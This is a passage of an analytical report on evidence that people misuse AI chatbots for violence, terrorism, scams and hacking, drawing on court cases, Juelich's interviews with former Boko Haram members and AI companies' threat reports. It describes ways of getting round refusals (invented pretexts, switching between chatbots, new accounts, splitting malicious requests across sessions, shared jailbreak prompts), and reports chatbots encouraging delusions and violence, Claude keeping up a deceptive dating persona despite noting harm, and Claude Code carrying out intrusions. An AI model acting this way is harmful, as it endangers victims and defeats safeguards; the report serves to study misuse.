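OpenAI's point about availability is a good one for the gun questions, since manuals and videos explain how to operate common guns. Ikner was also a student at FSU and could have seen for himself when the union was busy. A chatbot saves a little time, which may matter to someone sitting in a car minutes before an attack.

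ChatGPT's answers about news coverage are harder to dismiss. In two replies, it applied a threshold to his own university and told him that his figure was enough. A search engine would have found articles on how the media cover shootings, but it wouldn't have made that judgment for him. If the prosecutors are right that he was about to attack, ChatGPT may have affected how many people he meant to shoot by telling him he would get the attention he was asking about. But he had raised the subject of victims and publicity himself, and there is no way to tell from the log whether a different answer would have changed his mind.

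### When a chatbot allegedly feeds a delusion

In other cases the complaint is that the chatbot encouraged the person.

The Windsor Castle case is the clearest because the chatbot's replies came out in a criminal court. Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he got into the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and it called his plan to kill the Queen wise. He did not need a jailbreak to get these replies, and they gave him no information about crossbows or castles.

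Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. He had wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre. The judge found that he had homicidal thoughts and acted on them before he became psychotic, so the chatbot apparently didn't give him the idea. The court didn't need to decide whether he would have dropped it if the chatbot had objected, or if he had had nobody to tell.

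The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, makes a much stronger allegation against Google in one of several lawsuits described by Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch. Over several months, Gavalas came to believe that Google's chatbot, Gemini, was conscious and his wife. He drove to the cargo area of Miami International Airport with knives and tactical gear, expecting a truck carrying a humanlike robot. He planned to destroy the truck and kill the driver and any witnesses. Gemini had allegedly given him the location and the details of the truck.

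No truck came. Gemini then allegedly told him that the government was watching him and that he should abort the mission, and he drove home without hurting anyone. He killed himself three days later, in October 2025. His family alleges that Gemini had also encouraged his suicide.

Google has asked the court to dismiss the suit, and the judge had not ruled when Beck wrote. The company says Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that it referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The family's account and Google's could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and return to the story in the next. Counting the referrals wouldn't show what the chatbot said between them.

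If the allegations are true, Gemini's role differed from ChatGPT's in the FSU case, because Gemini gave Gavalas a target and a reason to go there, while Ikner chose his own target. The question of whether the information was available elsewhere does not apply here, since Gemini allegedly invented the truck it told Gavalas about.

In Connecticut in August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was part of a conspiracy against him. Some of ChatGPT's replies are public because he had posted videos of his conversations online. The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* also mentions a case in which ChatGPT reportedly fuelled a stalker's delusions.

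In all of these cases, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made the person worse. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot for hours because he is ill, and may become violent for the same reason. The log could look much the same either way. The Gavalas allegations are harder to explain by illness alone, because they include specific false claims that supposedly came from Gemini. But a full log would be needed to see who introduced each part of the story.

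### Three of 74

Estimating how common chatbot use is among attackers requires a list of attacks compiled without regard to chatbots, not just individual cases. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, lists 74 incidents in 2025: 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots. The attacks killed 50 people and injured 162.

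Firearms featured in 51 of the incidents (69%) and explosives in 17 (23%). Some incidents involved more than one type of weapon. Nearly all the weapons were conventional, and the companies' risk frameworks have no threshold for conventional weapons.

Zoschak and Keneally didn't record chatbot use. Three of the 74 incidents on their list (4%) match cases above with a public record of it: the Las Vegas explosion, the FSU shooting and the Palm Springs bombing. This is a minimum, since local court files may contain evidence of chatbot use in other incidents.

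It is also much lower than ordinary use would suggest. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. If the 92 suspects in the review were typical, about 31 of them would have used it. That estimate is probably low, because their average age was 29 and young adults use ChatGPT more. So either most of the suspects who used chatbots never mentioned their plans to them, or most of the relevant logs never became public. The records don't show how much each explanation contributes.

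Two of the three cases involved bombs, although explosives appeared in fewer than a quarter of the incidents. One possible reason is that building a bomb takes more research than firing a gun. Another is that police investigating a bomb have more reason to look for the source of the instructions. With only three cases, the difference could also be chance.

Calculating a real rate would also require counting the searches that found no chatbot use, which legal documents seldom mention. *Criminal Complaint* (Jacob, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn account from the federal Northern District of New York, illustrates the problem. It accuses Aaron Corey of trying to hire someone to kill two FBI agents and a prosecutor. According to Jacob, Corey described himself as an associate of 764, an online network that the FBI links to violent extremism and the exploitation of children. The complaint quotes his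 handwritten letters, phone calls and tablet messages at length but records no chatbot use.

The affidavit does not establish that Corey managed without AI. He was in jail when he allegedly made the plan, and the tablet messages went through a system that the jail recorded. The FBI had seized his phones and computers months earlier. Jacob states that the affidavit contains only the facts he thought necessary to establish probable cause, so he would have had no reason to include any chatbot conversation on those computers.

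The list of 74 also leaves out many of the cases described in this section. Zoschak and Keneally excluded attacks on property, killings with personal motives and cases that mental illness seems to explain entirely. They also left out an estimated 100 to 500 school threats for lack of information. The Palisades fire, the Abugharbieh case and the killing of Suzanne Adams would probably fall outside their definition, and so might Gavalas's trip to the airport. The 4% therefore applies only to violence with some link to extremism, online radicalisation or a wider grievance. No comparable list exists for violence that follows a delusion, where the allegations against chatbots are most serious.

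### What the records leave unproved about causation

Several people have sued OpenAI over the FSU shooting, and some make stronger claims about causation than others. Chabba's widow, Joshi, alleges in *Complaint* (2026) that Ikner planned the attack with ChatGPT's "input and assistance". She argues that his conversations, taken together, would have led any thinking person to conclude that he was about to hurt someone. Mall goes further in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, alleging that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August 2026 (Cross, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, 2026).

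Mall's claim is hard to reconcile with some details in Joshi's complaint. Joshi alleges that Ikner got both guns from his stepmother. He first tried the shotgun, the subject of his last question to ChatGPT, but it failed to fire. He then went back to his car for the Glock and shot people with it. According to Joshi, ChatGPT had explained the Glock to him too, including that it had no safety to turn off. If that's right, the chatbot's help with the gun he used amounted to telling him that he could fire it, once loaded, by pulling the trigger.

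Joshi's own argument, which is mainly about warning signs, is more plausible. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that most people who think about suicide don't become mass shooters, and that a frightened student might well ask about a shooting at FSU. That reply works for any single message, but much less well for the final morning, when the same user asked about a shooting at his university, the number of victims, the operation of two guns and the busiest time at the student union. Everyone now reads that sequence knowing how it ended, however, and to judge how alarming it should have been at the time, one would have to know how many other users send similar sequences and never hurt anyone. OpenAI could search its logs for them, but the plaintiffs can't unless a court orders the company to help.

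OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it couldn't have known what Ikner was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also relied on the First Amendment, a defense that a widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts alleged are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy. OpenAI could therefore win the motion because it owed no duty, or lose it, without the court deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

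Ikner's criminal trial is unlikely to settle whether the chatbot's answers made any difference. The jury will have to decide whether he committed murder, and prosecutors can use his questions to show that he planned it. They don't have to prove that the answers influenced him. A finding that he had already made up his mind would help both the prosecutors and OpenAI.

Court records are especially poor evidence of what a refusal would have done. Some would-be attackers might give up if a chatbot refused to help or talked to them about something else. Others would try again, like the alleged shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. People who try again end up in court files, but those who give up commit no crime, so there is usually no file on them.

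## Interviews with members of extremist groups and monitoring of their channels

Armed groups in war zones seldom leave behind chat logs like those police find on suspects' phones, so researchers have to rely on former members or on the online channels where supporters talk. Until recently they relied mainly on the channels, and experts concluded that the groups used AI largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

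In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, who researches technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published evidence of much wider use. Her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, is about Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. The conflict there has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Boko Haram's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

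### Who talked to Juelich

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports.

She had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and told France 24 that getting people to open up about AI takes a lot of trust building. People found this way can describe how a group works, but they are not a random sample, so researchers cannot use their accounts to calculate what share of the group's attacks involved a chatbot.

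The former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, Meta AI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

### Trainers and AI units

Foreign trainers, probably from the Islamic State's network, taught ISWAP members to use chatbots. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander describes dozens of members sitting around a big screen while the trainers, whom they called "the white guys", showed them how the chatbots worked. The trainers brought laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. According to HSToday, one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters, and the lessons covered ordinary prompting and jailbreaks. JAS members said they had training too, through different jihadist contacts.

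Both factions then set up AI units behind the front line. Former commanders said each unit had five to 20 people. The staff included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. They asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria helped with the accounts.

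Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots. They sent questions up to a commander or the unit and got answers back. To keep control, leaders limited access to trusted, trained people, as Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) explains.

A bomb-maker who questions a chatbot about bombs is very different from the novice in OpenAI's risk framework. He can spot some of the bad answers and fill in what a vague one leaves out. Partial help is therefore more useful to him than to a beginner, though he needs it less.

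### What they used the chatbots for

Former members described using chatbots before, during and after attacks. Before a raid, the units asked how to identify, maintain and repair weapons captured from the army. They also asked about explosives, including those delivered by drone, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. A former JAS commander said that advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. Other questions were about logistics and keeping operations secret. Some former members described asking for tactical advice during an attack and for a review afterwards of what had gone wrong.

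One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60 of them. With AI's help, he said, "we learned that it sometimes makes sense to only send 20." Armies have long known that small, well-coordinated units can do better than a crowd, and many books explain it, but these commanders may have first received this advice from a chatbot, in answer to their own question. Juelich told AFP that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions to what the internet and experienced commanders already provided, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

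The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attacks. ADF Magazine reports that former members called the restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive". Trained users invented an innocent reason for asking, tried another company's chatbot, moved to a new account when they lost one, or asked the foreign trainers for help.

The unit is more likely to get an answer if it can try several chatbots. As Juelich put it in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), "We are only as strong as the weakest one." Suppose each of six chatbots refuses a certain request nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all six refuse is 0.9^6, or about 53%. If the unit words the request in three ways and tries each version on every chatbot, the chance that it gets only refusals falls to 0.9^18, or 15%. Real chatbots tend to refuse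 the same things, so the true chances of getting only refusals would be higher. A benchmark that scores one model at a time can't measure this effect.

### Jumping the trenches

The Nigerian army was stopping ISWAP's attacks with trenches dug around its bases. A former member told Juelich that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and had used AI to learn how to do it. They practised repeatedly, and "the next time we attacked, we could jump".

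The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Whatever the chatbot told them was far from a reliable method, since more than two thirds of them died if those figures cover everyone who tried.

Stunt riders ask how to jump a gap on a motorcycle, and a physics teacher might too. It is an ordinary engineering question, so a chatbot that refused to answer would annoy many harmless people, and a refusal benchmark would have no reason to include it. Juelich told AFP that such a request isn't necessarily nefarious, but that guardrails should have worked on requests about explosives and hadn't.

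To catch the question about trenches, a company would have to know who was asking. It might work that out if the same account had also asked about bombs and army bases. But a unit with many accounts can split its questions among them, and a VPN can hide that the questions come from northeast Nigeria.

It's also unclear how much of the motorcycle tactic came from AI. Jamestown Foundation's *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* describes a 2025 raid that ISWAP carried out on motorcycles as uncharacteristic of the group, which had used heavier 4x4s against large bases. The Islamic State's affiliate in the Sahel had used motorcycles before. ISWAP could have taken the idea of motorcycle raids from that affiliate and the idea of jumping from the film, in which case the chatbot would have contributed only the advice on how to jump.

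### When it happened

Press accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 says the most recent took place in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. Chow, writing in July 2026, says Juelich did them over the past year.

The most likely explanation is that some outlets mistook the years the members described for the dates of the interviews. AFP, which interviewed Juelich, reported that the study covers AI use from 2023 through 2024, and that one former member could describe 2025. ADF Magazine reported that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. So most of them probably left in 2024 and spoke to Juelich in 2025 or 2026, which means some were remembering events from two or three years earlier.

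The release dates of the six chatbots offer a rough check on those memories.

| Chatbot | When it became available |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 |
| Claude | March 2023 |
| Gemini | March 2023, under the name Bard; renamed in February 2024 |
| Meta AI | September 2023 in the United States; April 2024 in Nigeria |
| Grok | November 2023, at first for some paying users of X |
| DeepSeek | November 2023; phone app in January 2025 |

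All six existed by the end of 2023, so the accounts are possible, but a training session early that year could not have covered Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek. It is also slightly odd that people who left in 2024 mentioned DeepSeek, because few people outside China used it before its app became famous in January 2025. The foreign trainers may have been well informed, or the name may have come from the one member who could describe 2025. Someone may also have heard of DeepSeek after leaving and mistakenly added it to an older memory.

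### How far to believe the accounts

Former members of a terrorist group have reasons to change their stories. One who hopes for lenient treatment might say that a chatbot or a foreigner improved the bombs. Another might exaggerate his closeness to important events, especially when speaking to a researcher from Cambridge. Juelich's long experience helps here, and so do the repeat interviews, because an invented story is harder to keep consistent the second time. Former members of the two rival factions also described similar training and units, which makes invention less likely, though people who once belonged to the same movement may also share its rumours.

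Some of the testimony may be second-hand, because the leaders restricted access to the chatbots. One former member said that "they would ask the AI" whenever something was unclear, which could mean that he was describing other people's use.

The public evidence includes no chat logs, which is its biggest gap. Without them, nobody can check what the units asked, which chatbot answered, how often a jailbreak was necessary, or whether the answers were correct. The accounts don't establish that every answer was accurate or that every attempt to use one worked, according to Al Jazeera's reporting on the study, as summarised in *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026) by the Greek news site Enikos. A group that regularly makes bombs gets better with practice. If its bombs improved after it started asking a chatbot, its members might credit the chatbot for what they had learned by experience.

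The AI companies may hold the missing logs, but the VPNs and the foreign contacts who helped with subscriptions would make the accounts difficult to find. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts and block related ones, and Anthropic said that its safeguards refuse requests about attack planning and explosives. In the quoted replies, neither company said whether it had found any accounts belonging to Boko Haram.

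There is also no comparison with a similar group that had no AI, so it is unclear whether the training helped ISWAP overrun several large army bases in the spring of 2025. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI reached Boko Haram by the same routes that have long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics between jihadist groups. A faction with good foreign contacts would therefore have received several kinds of help at about the same time. The laptops and secure internet connections might also have been useful without a chatbot.

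According to HSToday, Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made possible any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. But ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from the study, that improvements in recruitment, intelligence and procurement combine to enable complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". The interviews can't support a claim that strong, because former members can compare the group before and after it began using AI, which isn't the comparison needed to measure uplift.

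The interviews do support the conclusion that both factions thought chatbots useful enough to spend money, equipment and skilled people on them. So many people are unlikely to have invented the units, the rules about rank and the subscriptions.

The accounts also provide little evidence about current guardrails. AI companies told the New York Times in July 2026 that their safety measures had improved significantly since the period Juelich describes. The study doesn't test whether the same tricks would still work.

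### What monitors see in extremist channels

Unlike interviews, monitoring provides current evidence that doesn't depend on memory, but it mainly shows what people are willing to write in front of strangers.

In a June 2026 analysis, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, found that supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing extremist groups regularly discussed how to use AI, according to DW. Some channels on the messaging app Telegram were devoted to the subject. People shared prompts and links to their conversations with chatbots, worked together on ways to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Enikos reports that Al Jazeera found similar discussions on forums for Islamic State supporters, including some about getting information on weapons and bypassing guardrails.

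Shared prompts reduce the skill needed to misuse a chatbot. A person who could not devise a jailbreak can copy one, so the ability of a channel's most skilled member matters more than the average ability. But companies can also read some of these channels, and a prompt that hundreds of people use is easier to notice and block than one that a single person keeps private.

Shared subscriptions make it harder to judge intent from a whole account. In the Florida State University case, one man's questions became more alarming when read together. If five people use an account, their questions form no such pattern, and a worrying sequence may come from two people who don't know each other's plans. Sharing a standard ChatGPT subscription, which costs about $20 a month, also suggests that the users have little money, unlike the team with millions of dollars in Anthropic's risk framework.

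Much of what monitors find is still propaganda. *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) describes the Islamic State's growing use of AI for propaganda, recruitment and cyber operations, and its worries about anonymity. The group's West African branch, ISWAP, has used AI to edit videos and written messages, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. There are also signs of military use. Researchers who study the drones of JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, believe the group has used AI to help modify them.

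Propaganda was likely to dominate this kind of evidence because groups publish it. An AI unit that answers questions for a bomb-maker has no reason to post about it. The earlier view that jihadists used AI mainly for propaganda fairly described what monitors could observe, but it was weak evidence about uses hidden from them. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University who has studied jihadists' use of AI, told France 24 that Juelich's interviews supported what his research had begun to uncover.

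Monitoring is also a poor guide to how many people are dangerous. Most people who discuss an attack in a Telegram channel never carry one out, and some may be fantasists, journalists or police officers.

### The case for expecting little from AI

Analysts have warned since at least 2018 that armed groups and other non-state actors would misuse AI, as Broekaret and Clarke note. The best argument that these groups will gain little from it uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an "affordance", which is what a thing allows a particular user to do. For example, a low wall can be a seat for an adult but an obstacle for a toddler. Similarly, a technology matters to a terrorist group only if it lets that group do something worthwhile that its existing tools don't, at a cost and risk it can accept.

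Dynamite, patented in 1867, gave a few people with little money a way to destroy a building. Passenger jets gave hijackers a cabin full of hostages, and television gave them an audience of millions. A chatbot offers information, which extremist groups often already have. Guns, knives and homemade bombs are cheap, and people already know how to use them. A new tool can fail when a group most needs it. A chatbot can also give a confident wrong answer about explosives, and it sends the user's plans to a company that may tell the police.

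It follows that terrorists would adopt AI slowly and use it to do familiar jobs faster. They would write more propaganda, translate it into more languages and research targets in less time, without gaining new abilities. Analysts and US officials similarly told the New York Times, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that terrorist organisations usually adopt technology "cautiously, selectively, and pragmatically".

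The Cambridge interviews count most heavily against the prediction about speed. If the former members have the dates right, Islamic State trainers were giving lessons on chatbots in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release and sooner than many large companies. The factions also used chatbots for much more than propaganda. Their adoption was still selective, since leaders decided who could use the chatbots, and pragmatic, since the factions asked about their immediate problems.

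The claim that terrorists prefer reliable tools still holds, but it no longer implies that they will avoid AI. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich. He wanted the reliability that sceptics say terrorists look for, and he thought a chatbot provided it. The deaths in motorcycle training suggest that his confidence was at least partly misplaced, but a group chooses tools based on what it believes about them. Concern about anonymity also became less of an obstacle once somebody else supplied the VPNs, encrypted laptops and accounts.

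The evidence so far favours the sceptics on the more important question, which is whether AI brings new abilities or only efficiency. Every use the former members described was for a kind of attack the group could already carry out. Some said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but neither faction had managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. Juelich describes AI as an "operational assistant". Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert whom the Washington Examiner interviewed, has reached a similar view in her own research, and thinks interviews like Juelich's need to be combined with company data and intelligence.

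However, efficiency matters in a war. If 20 fighters could really do the work of 200, a commander could attack ten places with the men he used to send to one. This is a generous reading of one man's story, and small units can't take every target that a large force can. But a much smaller gain, repeated over hundreds of raids, could lead to more deaths than a single attack with an unfamiliar weapon.

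## AI companies' threat reports on scams, extortion and hacking

Juelich relied on former fighters' memories because she had no chat logs. AI companies have the logs for their own services, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports, mostly about fraud, hacking, surveillance and covert propaganda.

### How a company makes a threat report

Anthropic finds accounts to investigate through automated safeguards and its own investigators, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). OpenAI has also received leads from outside the company. WhatsApp tipped it off about a scam operation in Cambodia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Another group of scammers sent one of their text messages to an OpenAI investigator.

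The investigators then look for other accounts that the same people run, which they can identify through shared servers, email addresses or pieces of code. In one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The company bans the accounts, passes technical details to other companies and sometimes to the authorities, and adjusts its filters. Large scam centres usually try to start again with a few changes.

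Finally, companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI reported on just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others use it to run them. If "millions" means at least two million, people were using ChatGPT to run scams at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI doesn't explain what it counts as one use, and the scam networks described in published reports could account for a lot of that total or very little.

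An AI company can read the user's prompts, the model's answers and anything the user pastes in, such as a victim's reply or a list of stolen files. It usually can't see whether the victim paid, what the user did with any code the model wrote, or what the user asked another company's model. Anthropic also found hackers whose requests appeared to come from honest customers because they used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model.

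### A romance scam, step by step

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a scam, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", that targeted Indonesian men and was very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers advertised an invented dating and escort service, then charged their targets for a series of "tasks" on a fake dating platform.

| Step | What the scammers did | Where they used a model |
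|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Bought social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining | ChatGPT wrote promotional text and made a logo; the ad keywords selected the audience |
| First contact | Linked the ads to a flirtatious "receptionist", who sent men on to Telegram | An AI chatbot played the receptionist |
| Building trust | Continued the flirtation and invited the men to join the platform | Staff used ChatGPT alongside automated replies |
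| Making the platform convincing | Showed profiles of women and news of other clients' winnings | ChatGPT made a picture of a receptionist and helped with updates to the website; AI wrote the false news |
| Taking payments | Had a "mentor" press each man to pay for increasingly expensive tasks | ChatGPT wrote and translated the mentor's messages |
| Final payment | Invented more fees, took as much as possible and blocked the victim | ChatGPT produced daily reports with an estimate of how much to take from each man |

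ChatGPT also translated between the Chinese-speaking supervisors and their Indonesian-speaking staff. That may have been as useful to the business as the love messages, since supervisors had to be able to read the conversations to run the scam. The scammers could have used translation software for some of this work, or hired interpreters. The automated receptionist saved more labour, because it could talk to every man who clicked on an ad before staff had to get involved.

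OpenAI thought the targeted ads were a key reason the scam reached people. The scammers also needed Telegram accounts and a way to receive money. Refusals by ChatGPT would have made the operation slower and more expensive, but an advertising company or a bank could also have interfered with it.

Few of the requests would look criminal on their own. Translating a romantic message or helping with a website is harmless in most conversations. Other requests revealed the scams, because the scammers called the final payment the "kill" and some users who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

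It's hard to say how much money the scammers made. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest an income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and staff may exaggerate their results to please a supervisor. The published figures also need checking. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim, which OpenAI converts to $12,000, but it was about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

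#### What other scam networks did

The same report describes a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover the losses for a fee, and used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, sometimes asking for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. The FBI has publicly warned about the scam.

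Another network invited people to investment chats on WhatsApp. A person who joined saw about half a dozen investors discussing their trades with an expert. The scammers had written everyone's messages and translated the whole conversation from Chinese all at once. Before chatbots, a lone fraudster could have invented such a group, but only with good English and hours of work.

The network that WhatsApp reported probably operated in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet and ran several kinds of scam at once. Its users impersonated lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers, and made images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI also found job advertisements, records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations about detention and escape, so some of the people typing the prompts may have been victims of trafficking. Neither refusal benchmarks nor company risk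 frameworks describe people who misuse chatbots under threat. A refusal wouldn't discourage a worker who will be punished for missing a target, and banning the account doesn't affect whoever gave the orders.

### Existing methods and several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) concludes that offenders were "building AI into their existing workflows" rather than inventing new ones. The scams fit this description. People ran romance scams long before AI, and a scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT, as a legitimate company might, for staff schedules and dormitory places.

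OpenAI reported that a Russian-speaking group asked ChatGPT for malware, which is software for spying on or damaging other people's computers. ChatGPT refused the direct requests. The group then asked for pieces of code that could each have an innocent use, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone", because only the context shows whether they are abusive.

Experienced offenders learn to avoid the openly harmful requests that refusal benchmarks mostly use. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user developing spyware. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. Claude would have scored 90% on a benchmark made of the openly malicious requests, even though the user still got working spyware.

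Both companies also found offenders using several models. Chinese-speaking hackers asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their phishing with DeepSeek, and a Russian propaganda operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for video tools apparently made by other companies. Boko Haram's AI units tried another chatbot when one refused. These groups also used each model for the tasks it suited.

In a fraud described in Anthropic's September report, a Chinese app studio divided the work between three AI models and paid workers. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps, where users had to buy coins to keep talking. It advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude operated about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 real ones, an average of up to 94 messages for each real person. Paid workers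 ran the remaining profiles, with replies suggested by a smaller model from another company, and handled video calls, which Claude couldn't do. A third model made profile pictures.

Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the customer thought they were paying to talk to a person. In a few cases, including one in which a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued the role. Anthropic could detect the fraud by looking at the whole operation. The other AI companies would have seen requests for short replies and edited photographs, which look even more innocent.

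### From writing aid to agent

In most of these scams, a person read the model's answer and decided what to do with it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals were using models to carry out cyberattacks, not just to get advice on them.

The main example in Anthropic's report was an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. The criminal used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Claude write and run commands on a computer. Claude helped to find targets, collect passwords and enter networks. It also decided which data to steal, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing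 Claude in Attacks* (2025).

This kind of help is more like having accomplices than using a search engine. The criminal would otherwise have needed people who could break into networks, read accounts and write threats. Accomplices want a share of the money and might talk to the police.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign by a group it suspected of working for a state. The group connected Claude Code to existing security-testing programs, so Claude could run a program, read the result and choose the next step with little human involvement. The attackers got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries, according to Guru and colleagues.

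#### How common the agents are

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified the activity on each using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They left out banned accounts for which they had too little detail.

Preparation was much more common than live intrusion. Of the 832 users, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools for an attack, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Four in five had misused Claude Code, which is an agent, but it was unusual for users to let it conduct a whole attack.

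Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that Anthropic's detection may have improved in the meantime. The score gives extra weight to activities inside a victim's network, which partly explains why the users who did those things were rated the most dangerous. A high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded, because the score adds its parts together, and someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still rank high.

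The spying campaign got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. It stood out because Claude could link the techniques together by itself. Testing whether a model will help with each technique separately could therefore miss most of the danger.

#### The cases of 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that criminals, spies and a political activist were using AI agents. The activist, a French speaker who seems to have worked alone, targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, then published a tool that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

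Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In other intrusions, the same criminals went from first access to mass theft within hours. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it.

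People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents found and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. An agent lets one person attack more victims at once, but the damage to each victim depends on what the attacker finds.

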